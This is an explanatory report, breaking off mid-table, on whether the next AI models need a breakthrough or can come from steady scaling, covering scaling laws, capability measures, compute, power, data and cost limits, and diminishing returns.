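# Whether the Next AI Models Need a Breakthrough, and Whether AI Progress Outruns Social Institutions

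## What scaling, a plateau and a breakthrough mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2020, and forecasters disagree about two things. One is whether the next leading models will come from more of what developers already do or will require a new method. The other is whether laws, courts, schools and firms can adjust as fast as AI now changes. People tend to ask the two questions together because the time institutions have to adjust depends on how the technology develops. A legislature that needs three years to pass a statute can plan around a steady trend, but it can do little about an unforeseen jump. A long lull might let it catch up. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), raises both questions in one passage: will progress level off near human ability, and does society face upheaval over months or slow shifts over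 decades?

Part of the disagreement comes from writers using "scaling", "plateau" and "breakthrough" to mean different things. Some of them would agree if they used the same definitions.

### How developers build a leading model

The systems at issue are large language models, neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with pretraining, which adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Performance also depends on inference compute, the computation the model uses while answering. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and longer working often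 gives better answers. Developers began to train models explicitly for this with OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024.

According to Genewein and colleagues, the later training stages have, over about a year, started to match and overtake pretraining in how much computation they use. As a result, "scaling", which in 2020 meant a bigger pretraining run, can now mean more computation at any stage. Someone who says scaling has stalled may be talking about pretraining alone.

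"Generation" is also a loose term. Developers choose the version numbers, and a new number need not mark a natural break. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reproduces a list of 15 models that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, counted as state of the art. Nine of them, from three companies, came out between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Comparing GPT-4 directly with GPT-5 therefore makes a series of smaller improvements look like one large jump. In this report, a generation means a set of leading models clearly more capable than the set before, though where to draw the line between sets is a matter of convention.

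### The scaling law

The case for scaling began with a pattern in pretraining. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and its "loss" measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that follows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly, following a power law, as developers increase parameters, data or computation. Some of these trends span more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Details of the network's shape, such as its depth and width, had little effect.

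Kaplan's team also drew practical advice from the curves that turned out to be wrong. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) traced part of the error to their use of the same training schedule for every run, whatever its length, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, matched the schedule to the length of each run, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It used the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

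Their formula for the loss is the one most people now mean by "the scaling law":

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor that should correspond to the entropy of natural text, since even an ideal predictor could not predict a writer's next word with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite training data. A and B set the scale of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Computation enters indirectly, because a training run takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

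The form of the equation has held up better than its constants. Hoffmann's team published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the curve. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, with wide uncertainty, particularly on B. The new constants give a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla itself, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

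With the corrected constants in their unrounded form, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Doubling both Chinchilla's size and its data, which takes four times the computation, would lower its predicted loss to about 1.94. As size and data grow, the predicted loss keeps falling toward a floor of 1.82, but in smaller and smaller steps. Because the exponents are small, each further reduction takes much more computation. Critics such as Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) start from this point in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*.

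The law has two limits even in the setting it was designed for. First, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the 2022 formula describes the original data well, but that its predictions for larger runs worsen as the gap in computation grows. Second, the 20-to-1 ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train a small model for far longer than the ratio suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

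The larger limit is that the law predicts a model's error on text, not which useful things the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on tasks that people care about, and they warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide qualitative changes. For example, the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by little more than 1 per cent, yet Chinchilla's average score on a broad multiple-choice examination was more than 7 percentage points higher. A reader could not have predicted that gain from the loss curve alone, or whether the next 1 per cent reduction in loss would bring a similar one.

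### Two measures of ability

Researchers therefore measure trends in ability separately. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. Doing well on harder benchmarks raises a model's number more, so the index can still compare models after they reach top scores on the easier ones.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR times people on a set of mainly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the logarithm of the human time.

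The ECI has risen in something close to a straight line while the time horizon has grown exponentially, so the two measures can give opposite impressions of the same progress. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that they show the same picture on two scales, and the formulas support this. In the ECI, a model's expected score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. In METR's fit, success depends on the logarithm of the model's time horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. The logarithm of the horizon therefore plays the same role as capability in the ECI, and a straight line on the ECI chart corresponds to regular doubling of the time horizon. Because whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the scale, a plateau has to be defined more strictly, as a lasting fall in the rate of gain on the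 forecaster's chosen scale while spending continues.

### Four paths to the next generation

On the path of steady gains, developers add computation and data and refine their existing methods, and each new model performs about as well as the trend predicted. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so reaching a given level of performance takes about a third of the computation it took a year before. They attribute most of this improvement to many incremental changes and little to rare breakthroughs like the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's models are built on. Most people who say "scaling" include these incremental changes, although strictly they are new methods.

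In a lull, gains shrink even though spending continues, until another method starts a new run of improvement. Ge and colleagues see this pattern in recent history. In their account, pretraining levelled off when further scaling became too costly, many researchers believed that capabilities were reaching a plateau, and training for reasoning then started a second wave.

A sudden jump from a new method would put a model well above the earlier trend. Forecasters usually measure such a jump in years of past progress. For example, if a model today reached the score the trend predicted for 2030, it would be about four years ahead. The method counts as a breakthrough if adding more of the old inputs would not have produced the gain. A breakthrough may not cause a jump, because a new method can start out weak and improve over several years.

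The remaining path is self-reinforcing acceleration, in which AI systems help build better successors, which then help more. Growth speeds up without any single leap. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models this path in four phases: exponential growth at the pace of human researchers, a period when the growth rate itself keeps rising, faster exponential growth once machines do the research, and finally saturation at some high level. Even this path ends in a plateau, and the dispute is about how high that plateau is and how soon it arrives.

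### How levelling methods add up to a steady trend

Steady gains and a series of lulls are harder to tell apart than they sound. Many technologies improve along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the method approaches its limit. Suppose three methods can each add 10 points to some index of ability, and they reach the middle of their S-curves in years 2, 6 and 10. A method whose middle year is m has added 10/(1 + e^−(t − m)) points by year t.

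| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 24.8 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 28.8 |
| 14 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 29.8 |

From year 2 to year 10 the total rises by about 5 points every two years, although the gains from method A have nearly run out by year 6. An observer who saw only the last column would report a steady trend and no breakthroughs. The trend ends after year 10 because no method D arrived. If method B had come four years later, the observer would have reported a plateau and a recovery.

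Ge and colleagues model the case in which methods multiply each other's effect, as they think reasoning multiplies the value of a good pretrained model. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially, then grows at a falling rate, and levels off after the last curve has passed its midpoint. In their simplified model, the growth rate at any moment is roughly the number of methods that have not yet levelled off, so exponential growth can continue only if new methods keep arriving. When they fitted a single S-curve to METR's data, its midpoint fell in June 2025. That date deserves little weight because the fit rests on 15 models, the newest from November 2025, and minimises error in raw task length, so the few longest horizons largely determine the result. They present the fit as a warning about extrapolation, not as a forecast, and concede that the data alone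 cannot rule out continued exponential growth.

The picture of stacked S-curves supports opposite forecasts, depending on whether the next method arrives in time. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, expects it to. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study, describes his "cascade of S-curves", in which single technologies level off while their succession keeps overall growth exponential. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They tracked "ideas", meaning nouns that recur in abstracts, across 7.2 million computer-science papers. The stock of active ideas rose to a higher ceiling after the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, but each time it later dropped below that ceiling, more steeply after the transformer. They think a winning method draws researchers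 away from the alternatives that would have produced its successor. This evidence is a reason not to assume that one method will automatically follow another, but it concerns what researchers write about rather than what models can do, and a field with a narrowing vocabulary could still find the one method it needs.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether more computation, data and refinement will make the next model clearly better than the current one is a separate question from what human-level AI requires. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current approach is insufficient for human-level artificial general intelligence. The missing capabilities they list include learning that continues after training, much longer working memory and robust decision-making in interactive settings. The next several generations of models could arrive on schedule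 and improve a great deal while still lacking all three. Adding a missing capability does not necessarily require a dramatic breakthrough. They describe these capabilities as evolutions of the present paradigm, under active research at many laboratories, and reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as a wholly new architecture or training procedure.

Whether society would benefit from a pause is a question of values and policy that can't be determined from a scaling curve. Developers or governments choose a pause, whereas a plateau happens while developers are still trying to advance. Both can produce the same flat line on a chart, and Genewein's team lists deliberate slowdown among the possible bottlenecks, alongside shortages of data and energy. People can combine any view about scaling with any view about a pause. One person may want a pause because they expect scaling to work, while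 another may think a plateau is close and see no point in a pause.

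## The case that steady scaling is enough

People who expect scaling to produce the next generation of models say it will come from more computation, more data and many small refinements, and won't depend on any single new method. They argue partly that developers can still get more of most things that go into a model. They also point to the track record of people who announced that scaling had ended.

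Defenders of scaling often start with the autumn of 2024, when news outlets declared that larger pretraining runs no longer yielded worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

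The same article describes the change as a pause, which came about because companies had run short of chips and their researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead". Epoch AI gives another reason why OpenAI did not put GPT-4.5 through more of the later training. Doing so takes many experiments and a lot of purpose-made data, especially for a large model, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Epoch's researchers expected OpenAI to return to bigger pretraining runs with GPT-6.

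The people who said AI capabilities had hit a wall were wrong. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In the spring of 2026 Ethan Mollick, who had early access to GPT-5.5, wrote in One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* that "we are not done with the rapid improvement in AI". When the model was released, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. OpenAI benefits when people believe such forecasts, so the growth of the inputs is better evidence.

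### The inputs and what could stop them before 2030

Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) starts from that trend. At that rate, the hundredfold increase that used to separate one GPT model from the next takes about three years. You thinks a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but calls one every two years unrealistic because a company would need ten times more capacity each year. If 4.5-fold growth continued for four more years, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 410 times as much computation as the largest of 2026.

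Competing uses for the same chips could stop this growth well before any scaling law does. OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) at the start of 2025, according to You's estimate. A training run of 10^27 arithmetic operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments, and one estimate put the share used for inference at 44%.

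The supply of chips has so far grown quickly enough to ease such conflicts. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has increased 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or nearly fivefold a year. Some of that growth was a one-time gain from switching existing factories to AI chips. Before ChatGPT, these factories already made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, and they could change quickly to AI designs. Once AI has taken over most of the suitable production lines, further growth will depend on new factories and better chips. Growth could therefore slow before 2030 even if demand keeps rising.

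Spare electricity is harder to find. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia rates an A100 at 400 watts, so the chips alone would have drawn about 10 megawatts. You estimates that a run a hundred times larger would take about 800,000 H100s, a later chip about three times as good. At 700 watts each, those would draw 560 megawatts before cooling, or 56 times as much power for 100 times the computation. Newer chips do more work per watt, but power stations and grid connections take years to build, so a company with enough money and chips could still have to wait for power.

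At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the ideal amount of training text grows only with the square root of computation. A run of 10^27 operations would need about 58 trillion tokens, and one using 410 times the computation would need about 1,170 trillion, or 20 times as much. Developers can reuse text several times and have models write more, but people will not write 20 times as much in four years, and many sceptics expect data to run out first.

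Algorithmic efficiency is the input that depends least on physical supply. If it keeps improving threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a training run using the methods of 2030 will achieve as much as one 81 times larger using today's methods. This progress would continue for a while even if no company enlarged its training runs. It could slow if the easy improvements run out, or if researchers can't get enough chips for the experiments needed to find improvements.

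Money may set the limit for most companies. Developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars, and Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much, three of them without success. If the largest training run grows 410-fold between 2026 and 2030 while the price of computation halves every year, its cost will rise about 26-fold. A company that spent $2 billion in 2026 would then need $51 billion in 2030. Investors might pay that if revenue grows to match, but a few disappointing models could change their minds.

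Because these inputs multiply each other, a shortage of one does not necessarily end progress. Computation growing 4.5-fold and efficiency growing threefold together act like 13.5-fold growth in computation. If the growth in computation fell by half, to 2.25-fold, the combined rate would still be almost sevenfold. This is good reason to doubt that any one bottleneck will suddenly stop progress, but weaker reason to expect the present pace to last, because the inputs also depend on each other. Less investment would mean fewer chips, which would mean fewer experiments and slower algorithmic progress.

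### Why scaling needs repeated gains in efficiency

Chien-Ping Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, examines what it takes to keep moving along a scaling law whose returns diminish. The argument begins by splitting "compute" in two. Logical compute is the work that a plain reference version of the model would require, with every parameter active and every number stored at the same precision. The physical burden is the power and time that a developer spends to get that work done. The two are related by

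power × time = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here covers the whole system: the chips, the precision of the arithmetic, the design of the network, and the software that keeps thousands of processors busy. If a developer can leave most of a network idle for each token without hurting its predictions, the logical compute stays the same and the electricity bill falls. On this reading, engineering advances don't change the scaling law but make each step along it cheaper.

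Each further halving of the excess loss, the part above the loss's floor, takes much more computation. When a developer balances model size and data as well as possible, the excess loss is proportional to 1/C^κ, where C is logical compute and κ = αβ/(α + β). The corrected Chinchilla exponents give κ ≈ 0.18, so halving the excess loss takes about 47 times as much computation. Lu plots examples with κ = 0.063, where halving it takes about 60,000 times as much.

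To add time to the law, Lu assumes that a developer has the same physical budget every year and that efficiency doubles r times a year. After t years the total logical compute, as a multiple of one year's supply at the starting efficiency, is

1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r ln 2)

Putting eight years into this formula gives the following results.

| Efficiency doubles | Total computation | Excess loss left if κ = 0.063 | Excess loss left if κ = 0.18 |
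|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9× | 87% | 67% |
| Every 24 months | 44× | 79% | 51% |
| Every 16 months | 122× | 74% | 42% |

Doublings help, but the choice of exponent matters even more than their pace. The pace is also uncertain. The 16-month figure comes from a study of how much computation it took, between 2012 and 2019, to match AlexNet at recognising images. Lu also cites a more than 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a standard examination, which implies about four doublings a year. Lu acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. The falling price of an old level of ability is also weak evidence about the cost of training the next leading model.

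Lu's case is stronger than it looks, because the formula adds up all the computation since the start, while a single training run can use only what a company has available over a few months. With a fixed budget and no gains in efficiency, a run in year eight would be no larger than a run today, and progress from scaling would stop.

Budgets have grown enormously rather than staying fixed, and while they keep growing, a developer can pay for progress that efficiency has not made cheaper. Lu's relation shows how quickly the power required increases. To reach a run 410 times larger by 2030 in the same training time, a developer whose efficiency doubles every 24 months needs about 103 times as much power. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the developer needs 51 times as much. To keep power constant, efficiency would have to double every five and a half months. Repeated doublings are therefore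 strictly necessary only once spending and power supply stop growing, but without the doublings, that growth will stop soon.

### OpenAI's record of its pretraining error

Outsiders could only guess how pretraining was going inside the leading companies until OpenAI published its own measurements in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives figures for the company's base models (models judged on pretraining alone) from GPT-3.5 onward. OpenAI tests them on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data.

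The measure is log-perplexity, the same quantity as the loss in the scaling law. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing major results in mathematics at about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

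Log-perplexity has fallen unevenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to data from 13 models. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. The second, after a break in February 2026, falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The decline was uneven before the break too, since the drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is about as large as the first line's total decline. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

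So the people who said in 2024 that pretraining had hit a wall described OpenAI's pretraining fairly well at the time, but they wrongly expected the flat stretch to last. Raschka takes the new data as support for his argument from the year before that "pre-training is not plateauing, but it's boring." His point was that reinforcement learning was getting the attention while pretraining still supplied the knowledge that later training draws on.

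It is unclear whether the series confirms the scaling law, because the law relates error to computation and OpenAI's chart relates it to dates. The law predicts that error will stay flat if the runs stay the same size and fall steeply if they suddenly grow. OpenAI attributes most of the fall in 2026 to long-term investments in research and computation, and a smaller part to automation, but does not say how much came from research and how much from computation.

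We can't settle this from the scores alone, because nobody knows the floor for this sample of code. If κ is 0.18 here too, which is a guess, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes less than three times the computation with a floor of zero, but about 40 times with a floor of 0.6. A forecast that extends the line also depends on the rate assumed. A model would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the recent rate, but in almost three years at the earlier one.

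There are also doubts about the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and thezvi, who thinks this unlikely, notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and without a correction the chart would make the slow period look slower than it was. This would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The choice of test matters too, because a model with more code in its training mix should get better at predicting code, whether or not it has improved at anything else.

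Microsoft has since tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same sample with the same tokenizer. It scored 0.819, which Microsoft describes as close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company reaching about the same level is some evidence that the recent gains do not depend on one secret discovery, though Microsoft is not fully independent of OpenAI, its longtime partner.

### What "steady" can still mean

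The progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is a problem for the view that steady scaling is enough. Pretraining error hardly fell in those years, yet the models became much more capable, mostly through training for reasoning. OpenAI points out that written-out reasoning greatly raises a model's capability without lowering its perplexity. If more of the old inputs could not have produced those gains, then reasoning was a breakthrough, and the trend of those years depended on it.

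Defenders of steady scaling can reasonably reply that reasoning displaced larger pretraining runs because it was cheaper. Without it, companies would still have progressed by buying more chips, but more slowly and at greater expense. The fall in error in 2026 suggests that pretraining could still be improved. Willison (2026) quotes someone who writes that much of the variation in the performance of OpenAI's current models is "explained by just a single variable: model size".

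GPT-4.5 is evidence that pretraining alone would not have been enough. According to thezvi, its pretraining score is similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. People widely regarded GPT-4.5 as a disappointment, while OpenAI's president called GPT-5.5 a "new class of intelligence". If the scores are comparable, most of the difference between the models came from what OpenAI did after pretraining and from the tools around the model. A bigger or better base model was useful once developers knew how to train it further, which they could not yet do well at GPT-4.5's size in early 2025.

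Lu's argument about cost leads to a similar conclusion, since efficiency can't keep doubling unless people keep inventing things. Boaz Barak of OpenAI makes a similar point about pretraining: "With clever ideas, we can make this number smaller." If "scaling" includes every clever idea, only a complete halt to progress could count against the claim that scaling is enough, so the claim has very little content.

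A more useful version of the claim is that new methods keep arriving but no single one is indispensable. Removing any one of them would delay the next generation of models by months but not prevent it. Forecasters can test part of this claim by redrawing OpenAI's chart with training computation in place of dates, which Raschka says he would still love to see. If the models of 2026 lie on the same curve as their predecessors, larger training runs explain the change of pace. If they lie well below it, better methods or data explain much of the change, and the next question would be whether it came from many small changes or one large one.

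## The case that returns are diminishing

People can expect a plateau even if they accept that scaling still improves models. They can argue that each further gain costs more than the last, and that much of the recent progress came from sources developers can use only once. On this view, progress slows because nobody will pay for more of it, perhaps long before it reaches any technical limit.

### What a small exponent costs

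The argument starts from the scaling law. Succi and colleagues, who come to it from computational physics, write the law in its simplest form, without a floor:

L = A/N^α

N can stand for parameters, data or computation. Multiplying N by k divides the loss by k^α, so halving the loss requires k = 2^(1/α). If α is 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources. Succi's team puts the exponents of language models between 0.05 and 0.10 and compares them with those of the numerical methods physicists use.

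| Exponent | Error left after ten times the resources | Resources needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (most grid methods) | 1% | 1.4× |
| 0.5 (random sampling) | 32% | 4× |
| 0.10 | 79% | 1,024× |
| 0.05 | 89% | about 1 million× |

Physicists already regard an exponent of 0.5 as poor. Even so, Succi's team agree that language models have not hit a wall. They use "wall" only for a negative exponent, where more data would make the model worse. They object that the energy required makes this kind of progress unsustainable.

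Succi's team also gives a reason to think the exponent will stay small. In a theory they take from Sharma and Kaplan, a model learns by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells. If the data vary in d independent directions, halving the width of every cell takes 2^d times as many cells and cuts the error 16-fold, so the exponent is 4/d. The team takes d to be around 100 for modern chatbots, which would make the exponent 0.04. They add that irregular data would lower it further, but they base this on an analogy with turbulent fluids, not on measurements of language models. If the theory is right, better engineering cannot raise the exponent, because it depends on the data.

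Critics object that this arithmetic ignores the floor below which the loss cannot fall, and that the exponents for the part above the floor are nearer one third. Succi's team reply that a floor makes matters worse, because the total loss then falls more and more slowly. With an exponent of one third and a floor at a tenth of the starting loss, the floor makes up more than half of the remaining loss once N has grown more than 729-fold.

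The reply is correct, but it matters less than they suggest. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, no amount of computation could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, because the floor is 1.82. But developers need only small reductions in error to make the model more useful, and how much more useful depends on the task. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that errs on 1% of steps finishes 37% of such jobs, and one that errs on 0.5% finishes 61%. Repeatedly halving the error eventually brings little benefit, since going from 0.1% to 0.05% adds only 5 percentage points.

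In this example, halving the error rate per step also doubles the model's time horizon, the length of job it finishes half the time. If that error rate fell as a power of computation with an exponent of 0.1, each doubling would take 1,024 times the computation, or about 4.6 years at the present growth of 4.5-fold a year. METR found in a 2025 paper that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Sceptics can fairly conclude that larger training runs were not the main cause of this growth, and ask how long the other causes will last.

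### A forecast of test scores

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (December 2025), Shukla tried to use the scaling law for loss to forecast scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Shukla first fitted a polynomial to the scores of existing models, but dropped it because it never reached 90%, the score the essay uses as a stand-in for human-level AI. Shukla replaced it with an S-shaped curve through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 training operations and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25, with the exponent set at 0.34.

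The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 operations and 95% at about 5.6 × 10^25. At 10^25 operations, it rises at a rate of about 12 points per tenfold increase in computation. The rate falls to 3 points at 10^26 and to less than 1 beyond 10^27. Shukla summarizes this as 1 to 2 points for each tenfold increase.

These figures are shaky. Anthropic has not published how much computation it used for Claude 4.1. Meta says it trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the 70B model would have taken about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times Shukla's figure. The exponent of 0.34 is the one Hoffmann's team found for parameters. The exponent for computation is about half as large, which would spread the same rise in score over a much wider range of computation. The predicted gains also add up to a final score of about 99%, although the curve is supposed to level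 off near 95%.

MMLU-Pro scores are a poor test of the forecast. A model at 90% has only 10 points left to gain, so later improvements will look small even if ability is growing quickly. Some of those points may be out of reach because the questions are faulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in common benchmarks, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of another.

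Tests with more room for improvement have not followed Shukla's curve. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026). At Shukla's rate, a year's growth in computation would have added about 1 point. The comparison is loose, because the test is different and, according to the AI Index, developers may game popular benchmarks. Most of the gain probably came from new kinds of training, which Shukla's forecast leaves out. Shukla observes that a flattening graph seems to mark the end of progress "right before the next axis gets invented", and expects breakthroughs to come from these new kinds of training.

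### Whether developers will run out of text

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI compared the stock of public human-written text with the amount that models use. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* notes that Stanford's AI Index repeats similar projections that developers will exhaust the supply between 2026 and 2032. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), which discloses that Claude wrote it, gives a range of 2026 to 2028 if developers overtrain, or use much more text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends.

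The date depends on the size of the stock. News Anyway puts the stock at 10 to 50 trillion tokens, while Epoch AI's own 2024 estimate was about 300 trillion. At Chinchilla's ratio, 50 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 7.5 × 10^26 operations, and 300 trillion for one of about 2.7 × 10^28. A run of 10^27 operations would use up 50 trillion tokens. If runs kept growing from that size at the present rate, they would use up 300 trillion in a little over two years.

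A developer who runs out of text can still enlarge the model, but this won't reduce the part of the loss that the Chinchilla formula attributes to limited data, B/D^β. With the corrected constants, that part is about 0.075 for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, 0.02 for 50 trillion and 0.01 for 300 trillion. So by the time text runs out, more of it would lower the loss very little. Even a small reduction may matter, since Chinchilla did much better than Gopher with only a slightly lower predicted loss. The formula is also less reliable for datasets this much larger than those Hoffmann's team studied.

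Developers can have models write more training text, called synthetic data. A model's writing contains little information that wasn't already in the model, and a successor trained on it can pick up the model's mistakes. Synthetic data works better when a computer can check the result, because the checks add information that the first model lacked. For example, a developer can have a model write a million programs, run them all, and train the next model only on those that pass their tests.

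Reinforcement learning is less limited by the supply of human text, because it needs tasks to attempt rather than text to imitate. But each attempt teaches the model very little, as Toby Ord has stressed. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, while an attempt at a hard problem may take many thousands of tokens and only be marked right or wrong at the end. Many kinds of work can't be marked quickly and reliably. A shortage of human text could therefore slow progress in law or history while progress in mathematics and programming continues.

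OpenAI's record of its pretraining error shows no sign of a data shortage yet. The error fell fastest in 2026, the first year of the projected range. But OpenAI measures that error on code, the easiest kind of text for which to produce checked synthetic data.

### Orion and GPT-5

Late in 2024, Bloomberg reported that Orion, the model OpenAI had meant as its next big step, had fallen short of the company's expectations. According to News Anyway, other reports described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left that year to start Safe Superintelligence, said that scaling up pretraining no longer produced large gains. His opinion mattered because he had been among the strongest believers in scaling.

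Orion became GPT-4.5, and its disappointing reception confirmed the reports. But the reports were a poor guide to later progress, because OpenAI had already released o1, which used the method that produced the next gains.

The second episode was the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. More than two years had passed since GPT-4, and many people expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 was somewhat better than the reasoning models OpenAI had released a few months earlier. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, an older model, but brought it back within days because some users missed its manner. Several commentators took the launch as a sign that progress was stalling.

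GPT-5 also included a router, a program that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model. News Anyway treats this design as an admission that the old approach to scaling had reached its practical limits. But a router saves money on easy questions, which a company would want even if larger models were still improving. Since GPT-5 did not come from a larger pretraining run, its reception is little evidence of what such a run would have achieved.

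### Where more inference compute stops helping

Inference compute may also have diminishing returns. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, examined this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and three Anthropic models, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, usually far more than testers allow. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it was told whether each answer was right.

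They counted a curve as levelling off if its slope at the largest budget was less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The table also divides each average gain by the number of tenfold increases between the usual budget and the largest one, to make the tests easier to compare.

| Test | Usual budget (upper end) | Largest budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the largest budget |
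|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
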